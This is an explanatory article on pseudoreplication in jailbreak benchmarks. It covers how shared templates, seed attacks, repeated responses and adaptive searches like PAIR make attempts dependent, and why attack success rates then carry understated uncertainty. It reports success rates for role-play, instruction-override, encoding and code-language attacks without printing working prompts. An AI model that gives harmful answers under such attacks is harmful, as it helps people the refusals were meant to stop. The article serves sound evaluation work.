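# Pseudoreplication in jailbreak and red-teaming benchmarks: how many independent samples do templated attacks provide?

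## What is pseudoreplication, and why might it affect a jailbreak benchmark?

Pseudoreplication is the statistical error of treating related observations as independent, and so claiming more precision than the data can support. The term dates from 1984 in ecology, and biologists and neuroscientists have since adopted it. The error can also affect jailbreak benchmarks, which measure how often hostile prompts get an AI model to do something it should refuse. A benchmark may contain hundreds or thousands of prompts that are all based on a dozen or so attack ideas. If prompts based on the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the five-hundredth prompt may add very little information beyond the first fifty.

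### From a harmful request to a success rate

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violent crime or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round the refusal. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a current example from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They began with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and disguised them with twelve known attacks, role-play among them. The harmful request itself, before anyone disguises it, is the *base request*. (Maple and colleagues write "seed prompt" for this, which is easy to confuse with the seed attack defined below.)

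Two common ways to produce attack prompts in bulk are filling in a template and varying a seed attack. A *template* is a reusable wrapper, such as a fictional scene with a gap for different base requests. A *seed attack* is an original attack prompt that people or programs turn into *variants* by paraphrase, mutation or automated search. An *attempt* is one prompt sent to the model, together with the model's response and the verdict on that response. A *family*, which statisticians call a cluster, is all the attempts that share a template or a seed attack.

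MLCommons described the procedure for version 0.5 of its benchmark, since replaced by version 1.0. Testers first send the model 1,200 base requests unaltered, to measure how often it gives a harmful answer without any attack. A program then turns each base request into several attack prompts, and the model responds to each. A second AI model, the *judge*, receives each response together with the original base request and labels the response violating or non-violating. The labels go into a grid with a row for each category of harmful request and a column for each type of attack.

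The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of successes among those labels, calculated over either attempts or base requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a share of attempts, but that published figures usually give the share of base requests, or harmful goals, that the attacker achieved, and that studies use different rules for counting a success. The two rates are the same when each request is attempted once.

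Judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks on two models truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. The measured ASRs average 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly reports for the first model and does the reverse for the second. Collecting more attempts would not remove this bias. It is a separate problem from pseudoreplication, and fixing one does not fix the other.

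Companies publish such rates for new models as they come out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt breaks each model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figures for chemical weapons were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that includes a test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Anyone who uses results like these to choose a model is assuming that they also apply to attacks outside the test. How well they do depends partly on how many independent attempts the test included.

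### Leaf bags on a lake bottom

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) coined the term "pseudoreplication" for a misuse of inferential statistics, the methods used to draw conclusions about a population from a sample. Researchers commit it when they test for a treatment effect without replicating the treatment, even if they took many samples, or when their replicates are not statistically independent.

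Hurlbert gives the example of an ecologist who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates under one metre and ten metres of water in a lake. The ecologist fills sixteen small net bags with leaves, places eight together at a single spot one metre down and the other eight at a single spot ten metres down, collects them a month later, and runs a significance test comparing the two groups. If the test finds a difference, it is evidence only that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and the data can't rule that out because the ecologist tried only one spot at each depth. To draw a conclusion about depth, the ecologist has to scatter the bags over several places at each depth. Hurlbert therefore counts the places as the experimental units and regards the bags as something closer to measuring instruments.

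Sending fifty base requests through one template is like placing fifty bags at one spot. It may measure that template very well. Hurlbert accepts eight bags in one place as a measurement of that place, and says the error is pairing a design with an analysis that does not suit it. A benchmark can therefore use templates without being faulty, but it is an error to compute its uncertainty as though every attempt used a different template.

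Pseudoreplication is common. Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies in ecology and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. More than thirty years later, *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) examined 200 papers in which researchers had treated a parent animal and measured its young. Littermates share a parent and a womb, so the sample size is the number of treated parents. Only 22% of the papers used the correct sample size, 46% contained pseudoreplication, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

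Much of the confusion comes from mixing up replicates and repeat measurements. A *replicate* is an independent instance of the thing under study, whereas a *repeat* measures the same instance again. Bell (2016), in *Replicates and repeats*, discusses a mouse experiment with a reported sample size of seven, though the seven values came from two mice and the correct figure was two. Biologists often call the two kinds "biological" and "technical" replicates. Usage varies, though. Minitab's software help page *What is a replicate?* separates replicates from repeats much as above, while Vaux, Fidler and Cumming (2012), in *Replicates and repeats*, use "replicate" for the kind that *cannot* test a hypothesis.

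A jailbreak attempt can be both a new instance and a repeated measurement. Sending an identical prompt a second time is only a repeat, but putting a new base request into an old template gives a new instance of a request and another measurement of the same template.

Later authors also disagree on how much the term covers. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses it for any failure of independence among observations that the analysis ignores, and Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, uses it about as broadly. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, use it more narrowly, for cases where there are more data points than genuine replicates and every data point is treated as independent. Hurlbert's own wording is narrow in another way, since it covers only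 tests of treatments and so excludes an interval around a single model's ASR. The broad sense is therefore the useful one for benchmarks, but it is easy to overuse. Davies and Gray (2015), in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, accept that the problem is genuine but warn ecologists against raising it wherever data are messy or a design is unusual.

### Standard errors and what they take for granted

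If you ran a benchmark many times, each time with a new set of prompts of the same general kind, the ASR would vary a little from run to run. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. A *95% interval* usually extends about two standard errors (1.96) either side of the measured rate. If the standard error is right, about 95 of every 100 such intervals will contain the true rate.

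Nobody reruns a benchmark hundreds of times to find the standard error, because for independent attempts a formula supplies it. With n attempts and a success rate p, the binomial formula gives

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Making four times as many attempts halves the uncertainty in the measured success rate. The formula is correct when attempts have the same chance of success and are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Authors do not always mention this condition. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does state that its theorems apply to trials that are "approximately independent" when it works out how much a benchmark of, say, 520 prompts can establish about a model's safety.

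Lazic (2010) shows how wrong a confidence interval can be when that condition isn't met. In the example, a researcher picks two rats from a population whose average score on a test is 50, and measures each rat ten times. Treating the twenty values as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow and excludes the true average. Averaging each rat's ten values first, and using only the two averages, gives −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is too wide to be much use, but its width correctly reflects how little two rats can reveal about all rats. Measuring the same two rats another hundred times would shrink the first interval but leave the second about as wide as before.

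The two answers differ according to how much more alike measurements on the same rat are than measurements on different rats. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, which is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. For Lazic's rats, it is 83.3 / (83.3 + 16.6), or 0.83.

In a benchmark, the groups are families of attempts, such as those that use the same template. If ρ is 0, knowing which template an attempt used does not help predict whether it succeeded. If ρ is 1, each template either works on every base request or fails on every one, so 500 attempts through ten templates provide no more information than one attempt per template. Real benchmarks can fall anywhere between, so ρ has to be measured. Even a moderate correlation can greatly increase false positives. Lazic cites a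 calculation for two groups of ten observations with a correlation of 0.30, in which a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 37%.

### An invented benchmark

In an invented example, a tester puts each of 50 base requests into each of ten templates and sends each of the 500 resulting prompts once to the same model.

| Template (invented data) | Successes out of 50 | Success rate |
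|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4% |
| B | 4 | 8% |
| C | 5 | 10% |
| D | 8 | 16% |
| E | 10 | 20% |
| F | 14 | 28% |
| G | 18 | 36% |
| H | 23 | 46% |
| I | 30 | 60% |
| J | 36 | 72% |
| All ten | 150 out of 500 | 30% |

The usual calculation uses only the bottom row. With p = 0.30 and n = 500, the binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 26% to 34%.

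The other ten rows do not fit that calculation. If the choice of template made no difference and every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, each template would succeed in about 15 of its 50 attempts, and roughly 19 templates in 20 would score between 9 and 21. In the invented data, only E, F and G fall in that range. Four templates fall below it, and the three above it, H, I and J, account for 89 of the 150 successes.

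So the ASR depends heavily on which templates the tester happened to have. If the tester had used another template as weak as A instead of J, there would have been 116 successes instead of 150, and the ASR would have been 23.2%, which is outside the interval. A second template as strong as J in place of A would have raised the ASR to 36.8%. Each of these changes replaces only one template in ten. Replacing both I and J with templates as weak as A would have lowered the ASR to 17.6%, and a wholly new set of ten might differ from the original by more than two templates.

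The attempts are also related in a way the table doesn't show: each base request appears once in each of the ten templates. A request the model readily refuses may fail in most of them. Maple and colleagues had a version of this problem in the MLCommons benchmark, where they repeatedly transformed the same 24 requests per hazard. They cite it, along with judge errors, as a reason for not publishing each model's results by hazard until they can include margins of error.

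Writing more base requests would ease the second difficulty but not the first. If the tester of the invented benchmark wrote 5,000 requests instead of 50, and every template kept its success rate from the table, there would be 50,000 attempts and the binomial formula would give an interval of 29.6% to 30.4%. Replacing template J with another like A would still lower the ASR by almost seven points.

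## How are attempts in real benchmarks related, and how strongly do they agree?

In the invented benchmark, attempts are related when they share a template or a base request. Testers of real models also create related attempts when they write several versions of one attack, sample many responses to an identical prompt, or let programs revise a failed prompt until it works. These links are fairly easy to count, but finding out whether linked attempts also succeed and fail together is harder, and few researchers have tried.

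### Four kinds of dependence

Variants are *nested* in seed attacks when each variant comes from exactly one seed. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, wrote 363 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair combined text with an image, and the other was a text-only equivalent. That makes 726 prompts but only 363 attack ideas. Each red-teamer wrote about 28 prompts on average, so a red-teamer's habits may link different pairs too. Four models responded to every prompt, which gave 2,904 responses, and 17 annotators produced 47,408 ratings of how harmful the responses were. Using the number of ratings as the sample size would count each attack idea about 130 times.

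Templates are *crossed* with base requests when every template is combined with every request, as in the invented benchmark. Each attempt then belongs to two groups, one for its template and one for its request. Early researchers got their templates from the internet. For example, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) used 78 jailbreak prompts from a single website. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) has a crossed design, with 100 inputs in each of 37 jailbreaks, or 3,700 attempts per model. Its inputs came from ordinary tasks such as code generation, so not all of them were harmful requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran 36 settings of one attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, for 3,600 attempts per model.

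Repeated responses to one prompt are related because they share that prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, 100 times each without any jailbreak. They count successes by request, so the 5,000 responses give a sample size of 50.

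Kaur discusses a similar case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each, or 1,640 responses in all. On four of the prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of those four, about half the responses were judged this way. If such responses had been scattered at random over the 1,640, two or three would rarely have fallen on the same prompt.

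In an *adaptive search*, each attempt depends on the outcome of earlier ones, because the attacker revises the prompt after seeing the model's response. PAIR, the method in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), works this way, using one language model to refine prompts against another. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with three lines of search per request and up to three rounds in each, so one request could produce nine responses. Their rewriting attack could produce 25. If a search stops at its first success, its record is a run of failures followed by one success, and the share of successful attempts depends on the stopping rule as well as on the model. Kaur therefore counts an entire search as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts during it. A second trial begins only when someone starts over with a different operator or random seed.

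### Inside the MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, combines several of these structures. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on twelve models and chose 264 base requests from them. For each kind of harm, they kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two models, ranked those by how many models responded safely, and took the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to disguise. This procedure removes requests that nearly every model answers and requests that no model answers. The remaining ones are probably closer in difficulty than a random selection would be, so knowing the request may help less in predicting whether an attempt will succeed.

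Maple and colleagues also selected the settings for each attack, keeping those with the highest success rates on about 15 other requests and three models. Some attacks include their own adaptive search. When an attack garbled a request, the team substituted a prompt made with a different attack from the same category. To group attempts into families, an analyst would therefore need a record of which attack actually produced each prompt.

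MLCommons keeps that record and the assignment of attacks to requests confidential, partly so that developers can't train their models for the test. It also doesn't publish the total number of attempts. The team ran twelve attacks on eight models and excluded one attack from the results because of a problem with the judge. If every request had gone through the eleven remaining attacks to all eight models, there would be 23,232 scored attempts, but they would still come from 264 requests and eleven attacks. The headline rates, 11.08% unsafe responses without an attack and 18.65% with one, have no margins of error.

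The data for checking the judge have the same structure on a smaller scale. Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 responses, which came from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates are less certain than they would be with 859 independent responses, because another 15 requests might have been easier or harder to judge.

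*Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), a study of jailbreak defences, compares success rates with a standard test for two proportions and states that its tests "treat prompts as independent". This makes the assumption explicit, which is useful, but the assumption may still be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. Kaur examined nine public disclosures about leading AI models, and none reported how the tests were related.

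### Duplicate requests

Base requests can be related before anyone adds a template. The best-known case is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared each request with every other request in the set and called it duplicated if its similarity to at least one of them reached a threshold. More than 45% of the requests were duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99, where the matches are almost exact copies.

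Questions on one subject will always resemble each other somewhat, so a similarity threshold is hard to interpret on its own. Golchin and Wetter ran the same check on equal-sized samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had a much smaller share of duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%, but its matching mathematics sample had only 3.5%.

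The 11% figure accounts for only 57 of AdvBench's requests, so the number of different requests depends on how the other 463 group together. If they were all versions of one request, AdvBench would have 58 distinct requests, and if they came in pairs, it would have almost 290. Golchin and Wetter argue that each group represents a single malicious intent, so one response is enough to show how a model handles the whole group. Their similarity check can't establish that, because it uses only the text of the requests. Even identical requests can have different outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 50 plain requests. One of their judges, a Qwen3 language model, found no successes when they took one response per request, but counted half of the requests as successes when they took 100 responses per request.

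Duplication led later researchers to use much less of AdvBench. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests, chosen to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, which they credited to *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. With 50 requests, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points, and a rate near one half has a 95% interval of about 14 points either side even if all the requests are independent. By Golchin and Wetter's count, about 57 requests have no near match at the 0.85 threshold, so a subset of 50 must leave out at least a few distinct ones. If the other 470 requests were all copies, leaving them out would lose nothing and the wide interval would be correct.

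Benchmark designers can also avoid duplicates from the start. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced 313 forbidden prompts, all checked to be distinct. Some were written by hand, some were generated with language models, and others were taken from existing benchmarks. Because of this borrowing, two benchmarks with different names may overlap, so a model that does well on both has not necessarily passed two independent tests.

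### How much does the text cluster?

Few prompts are exact copies, so researchers have also looked for groups of similar prompts. They usually use an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers serve as coordinates that place each prompt in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where related prompts should lie close together.

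Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured this with the Hopkins statistic. It compares distances from randomly placed points to the nearest prompt, u, with distances from actual prompts to their nearest neighbours, w:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

If the prompts are spread at random, u and w are about equal and H is near 0.5. If the prompts form tight clumps, most random points fall between the clumps, so u is much larger than w and H approaches 1. H was between 0.61 and 0.66 for the three parts of HarmBench, and between 0.73 and 0.88 for four subsets of Garak, a program that probes models with many automatic attacks.

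The Garak figures are high, but 0.5 is a poor baseline for text because sensible English fills only a small, irregular part of the embedding space. Prompts on one subject fill even less of it, so nearly any real collection should score above 0.5. All fifteen collections that Llewellyn and colleagues tested scored above 0.6. A set of world history questions scored highest, at 0.896, and the mathematics problems in GSM8K scored 0.707, more than any part of HarmBench.

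That last result seems to conflict with Golchin and Wetter, who found more than four times as much duplication in HarmBench as in GSM8K. Both can be right, because one collection can contain some near-copies but otherwise be well spread out, while another has no copies but forms several broad clumps. The standard error would depend on whether prompts in the same group share outcomes, but neither measure includes outcomes.

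Most of the standard errors of the Hopkins statistics are below 0.001, but Llewellyn and colleagues obtained them by computing the statistic 1,000 times on the same prompts. These errors measure only the noise in the calculation, and the statistic could change by much more on a new set of prompts from the same source.

Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by a measure based on distinctive words and 0.19 by embeddings. This was more than three times their similarity to 9,089 real chatbot queries, which was 0.057 and 0.055. The result is good evidence that benchmark prompts are unlike ordinary traffic, as Kaur intended to show, but weaker evidence that they are redundant, because cookery questions would also resemble each other more than they resembled a mixture of all user queries. A better comparison would use equally large sets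 of ordinary prompts that each keep to one subject, much as Golchin and Wetter did with school mathematics.

### From similar text to similar outcomes

Prompts with similar wording can have different outcomes, for instance when one word triggers a refusal, and differently worded prompts can succeed for one shared reason. Data from Llewellyn and colleagues show that wording can be only loosely related to outcome. They collected 25 responses to each Garak prompt from two small models and fitted a model that gives all prompts in a text cluster the same chance of success. With Mamba-2.8B, the clusters reduced the error in predicting new outcomes by 73% for one of the four Garak subsets, but by only about 4% for the subset with the highest Hopkins score.

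Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested for correlated outcomes on four benchmarks. Three consisted of reasoning questions and one of news articles to summarise; none concerned jailbreaks. They recorded which of 12 to 14 models answered each question correctly, then measured how similar these records were between questions. For comparison, they randomly shuffled each model's results among the questions, which keeps the model's overall score the same but breaks any link between questions.

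A test on the whole range of similarities gave a p-value of 0.00002 for each set of questions, which is very strong evidence of a pattern. Tests on the *average* similarity gave p-values between 0.5 and 0.6 with two of the three measures. One of those two is Hamming similarity, the share of models whose results agree on two questions. Its average depends only on how many questions each model answered correctly, and shuffling doesn't change that. The test therefore could not have found a pattern, so its high p-values aren't evidence against one.

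The test by Siska and colleagues detects both families of related questions and differences in difficulty among unrelated ones. It does not distinguish between them, so its low p-values do not prove that the questions come in families. If unrelated questions vary in difficulty, most models will answer the easy ones correctly and get the hard ones wrong, which makes their records more alike than shuffled records. The binomial standard error is still valid in that case, as long as each question is a separate random draw. It is wrong when questions arrive in batches, such as twenty hard ones that share a template.

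Their search for a cause is more helpful. Similar wording went with similar results only for the news summaries. Another question set, ANLI, comes with human explanations of why a model got each question wrong, and these explanations did predict which questions had similar results. For example, questions that models got wrong because they required arithmetic tended to have similar results. If jailbreaks behave the same way, two prompts with different wording could belong in the same group because they exploit the same weakness, and a search for similar text would miss the connection.

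Siska and colleagues also varied the weight of each question at random to see how much scores depended on the mix of questions. A model's score on the reasoning benchmarks could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, the two best models swapped ranks in about half of the weightings.

For jailbreaks, an appendix to Van Doren and Ford comes closest to reporting a measured correlation. They fitted a statistical model that uses the AI model, attack strategy, prompt type and kind of harm to predict whether a rating will count as a successful attack. They also included random effects for prompts and participants. The prompt effect treats prompts as draws from a larger population and captures how much more or less successful each one is than those factors predict. The variance was 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for participants.

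These variances are on an underlying scale of log-odds, where a model of this type assigns chance a fixed variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The share that belongs to the prompt is therefore

3.67 / (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29) = 0.50.

This strong correlation is between ratings that share a prompt, not between prompts that share a template. It is also lower when outcomes are recorded only as success or failure. At a success rate of one half, a correlation of 0.50 on the underlying scale becomes roughly 0.33. Some of the correlation also comes from agreement among annotators. About 16 annotators rated each response, and the fitted model has no separate term for the response, so their agreement about one response can appear as similarity between all the responses to that prompt.

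The same appendix also compares larger families of prompts, grouped by strategy. After adjustment for the other factors, role-play prompts had a 28.5% chance of success and prompts that told the model to ignore its instructions had 4.7%. Across the six named strategies, the variance in log-odds is about 0.5, part of which is estimation error. This is about a seventh of the variance between prompts, so two prompts that share only a broad strategy seem to have far less in common than two ratings of the same prompt. A template is more specific than a strategy but less specific than a finished prompt, so the correlation between prompts built from the same template may well lie between the two.

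### Success rates template by template

Success rates often differ widely between templates in real benchmarks too. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found average unsafe-response rates of 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. Attacks that encode the request, override the model's instructions or alter the spelling and wording had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. These category averages can hide further differences between attacks in the same category.

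Maple, Kumar and Tapwal report results for individual templates. They tested three PAIR templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and authority endorsement, against two small open models. They ran each template on the same 100 HarmBench requests with one, two or three rounds of refinement.

| Target model and rounds | Role-play | Logical appeal | Authority | At least one succeeds | Expected if unrelated |
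|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, two | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, three | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, two | 53% | 56% | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many requests would succeed with at least one template if templates succeeded independently of one another. If weaker templates succeeded only on requests where the best template also did, the column before it would match the best template's success rate, which is 24% in the top row. The actual figure there is 48%, almost exactly what independence would produce. With PAIR, the base request therefore seems to create little correlation between templates.

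The choice of request affected success more for the other attack in their study, which teaches the model a made-up code and then asks the harmful question in that code. At one level of scrambling, each of six versions of the attack succeeded on between 12% and 23% of requests. If their outcomes had been unrelated, at least one version would have succeeded on about 61% of requests, but the actual figure was 42%. Some requests were evidently easier than others for all six versions.

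As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of ρ for attempts that share a jailbreak template. Kaur assumes a value of 0.1 to illustrate the effect of clustering. The success rates from Maple, Kumar and Tapwal allow a rough calculation. The variance between families is the variance between template success rates minus the variance expected by chance with 100 requests per template, and ρ is the variance between families divided by the total variance.

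For PAIR with three rounds, ρ is about 0.02 on Mistral-7B and 0.01 on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with about 0.43 for the 36 versions of the code attack on Mistral-7B. The gap arises partly because PAIR's templates are instructions to the attacking model, which writes a new prompt for every request. Prompts made from a fixed wrapper share much more text, so their outcomes may agree more. The choice of versions also matters, because mixing versions that always fail with strong ones gives a high ρ. Of the code attack's 36 versions, 15 failed on all 100 requests, while others succeeded on as many as 81. A tester who dropped those 15 would get a lower ρ from the same model.

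The low values for PAIR are also very uncertain because they come from only three templates. The usual 95% interval for Mistral-7B, which is approximate for outcomes of this kind, runs from 0 to about 0.55. More requests per template would hardly narrow it.

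## Does it depend on what the success rate is meant to show?

A high intraclass correlation can make a standard error wrong for some claims but not for others, even when the claims rest on the same data. It depends on the *estimand*, the statistical term for the exact quantity that a number is meant to estimate. Until a tester states the estimand, nobody can say whether 500 related attempts amount to 500 replicates, 50 or ten.

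### Three claims from one table

In the invented benchmark, ten templates each carried the same 50 base requests, and 150 of the 500 attempts succeeded. The tester could report this result in at least three ways:

- This model fails on 30% of these 500 prompts.
- These ten templates succeed 30% of the time on harmful requests in general.
- Attacks of this kind succeed 30% of the time.

"This model fails on 30% of these 500 prompts" gives a *fixed-set rate*, the success rate on exactly the prompts in the benchmark. Because this rate doesn't cover other prompts, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty. If the model always responded to a prompt in the same way, 30% would be a complete count with a standard error of zero. Most models vary their responses, so a second run might produce 145 or 156 successes instead of 150. The replicate is therefore a fresh response to a prompt, and responses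 collected separately are independent for this purpose, however similar the templates are.

The binomial formula usually overstates the uncertainty of a fixed-set rate. Suppose that 100 of the invented prompts always succeed, 300 always fail, and the other 100 succeed half the time. The average is 150 successes, but only the last 100 prompts can change between runs. If pᵢ is the chance of success for prompt i,

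standard error = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n = √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.01,

or one percentage point, about half the binomial figure of 2.05. The two formulas agree only if every prompt has the same chance of success. A tester needs at least two responses per prompt to estimate the smaller figure, but with only one response the binomial interval errs on the safe side.

The other two claims concern a *population rate*, the success rate over the wider set of attacks the benchmark is supposed to represent. In "these ten templates succeed 30% of the time on harmful requests in general", the templates are still fixed, but the 50 requests stand in for many others. The replicate is now a base request together with its ten attempts. The tester would calculate the share of the ten templates that succeeded on each request and base the standard error on how much those 50 shares differ.

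The table of invented results limits the shares but doesn't determine them. If all the requests are equally difficult and successes fall on them independently, the standard error is about 1.8 points. If every template succeeds on the easiest requests first, so that the two requests that get through with template A also get through with the other nine templates, the standard error is about 4.2 points. The binomial figure could therefore be slightly too large or less than half the correct value.

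The claim that "attacks of this kind succeed 30% of the time" covers more than the templates tested, so the templates are a sample too. The ten success rates in the table have a standard deviation of 23.1 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 7.3 points. Including the choice of requests could raise it to about 8.5. Adding more responses or requests would barely reduce the standard error.

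| Claim (invented data) | Fixed | Sampled | Replicate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These 500 prompts | Templates and requests | Responses | Response to a prompt | 0 to 2 points |
| These ten templates, any harmful request | Templates | Requests and responses | Base request | 1.8 to 4.2 points |
| Attacks of this kind, any harmful request | Neither | Templates, requests and responses | Template, and base request | 7.3 to 8.5 points |

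### Questions in the benchmark and questions like them

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which makes a similar distinction. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. These are the fixed-set rate and the population rate, measured for correct answers instead of successful attacks. The data came from 22 leading models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and did not include jailbreaks.

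The usual confidence interval for a benchmark score is calculated from the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which means there is good evidence that one does better on these questions but not that it would do better on similar ones.

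Two reasoning tasks in the NIST data help to explain why. One has questions about small tables of data and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid, and the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both. In NIST's mixed models, results on the same question were more consistent for the table task than for the logic task, but the table questions differed more from each other. With equal numbers of questions and responses, the fixed-set rate would be more precise for the table task, because it varies only when responses to the same question vary. The differences between questions matter when someone generalises to new questions.

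NIST's approval of the usual interval for generalized accuracy does not extend to templated benchmarks. The interval is valid if each question is drawn separately from the wider set. In the invented benchmark, the tester combined ten templates with 50 requests to make 500 prompts, so there are only 60 separate draws. When the success rate is meant to describe attacks of this kind in general, the usual formula still gives a standard error of 2.05 points, less than a third of what the spread between templates implies.

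### A population of goals

"Similar questions" and "similar attacks" are both vague descriptions of a population. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers define the population with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution specifies which base requests an attacker might make and how likely each one is. The conditions include the attacker's resources and information. An ASR then estimates the probability that an attack made under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution. In practice, testers use a judge to approximate the success criteria and a list of base requests to approximate the goal distribution.

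They compare ASRs to results from a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, the first group did better. The claim that the treatment is better also covers patients outside the trial, so it needs further support. Likewise, if one jailbreak has an ASR of 65% and another has 40%, the first did better in the test, but the claim that it would do better elsewhere needs further support.

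The unit in this framework is the goal. The framework's formal definition includes a distribution over base requests but not over templates, so it suits the claim about ten particular templates better than the claim about a whole class of attacks. For the broader claim, a tester would need to add a distribution over attacks, such as all the templates posted on certain public forums in a given year. The tester also has to specify how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict, because the chance that a single response succeeds differs from the chance that at least one of 392 does.

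A large sample can also represent the wrong population. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI providers' usage policies. For the prompts about political activities, they reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Counting replicates correctly would not have fixed this, because the prompts did not represent harmful requests.

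### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have debated the same question for sixty years. Their experiments usually test participants on a set of stimuli, such as words, faces or sounds. Traditional analyses treat the participants as a sample of people in general, but the stimuli as *fixed*, as though no others existed. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on psychological statistics, traces the criticism of this practice to Coleman in 1964. Clark's 1973 paper on "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" made the criticism widely known.

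An experiment might test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 20 of each. Even if nouns and verbs don't differ in general, the chosen nouns may happen to be slightly easier. With enough participants, the difference will be highly significant, but another 40 words might reverse it. In a templated benchmark, the base requests correspond to the participants and the templates to the words.

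Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and analysed them with several tests. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among participants or among items, but not both, gave at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. With the usual 5% threshold, that means a false positive at least half the time. Tests that allowed for both kinds of variation became very conservative when one kind was small, and so were more likely to miss real effects.

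Later authors found the same problem outside language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, discuss studies of implicit attitudes that show participants photographs of particular Black and White people. Researchers who run these studies want to learn about attitudes to groups, but rarely allow for their choice of photographs. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, make the same criticism of brain-imaging research and say that its conclusions technically apply only to the exact stimuli in each study.

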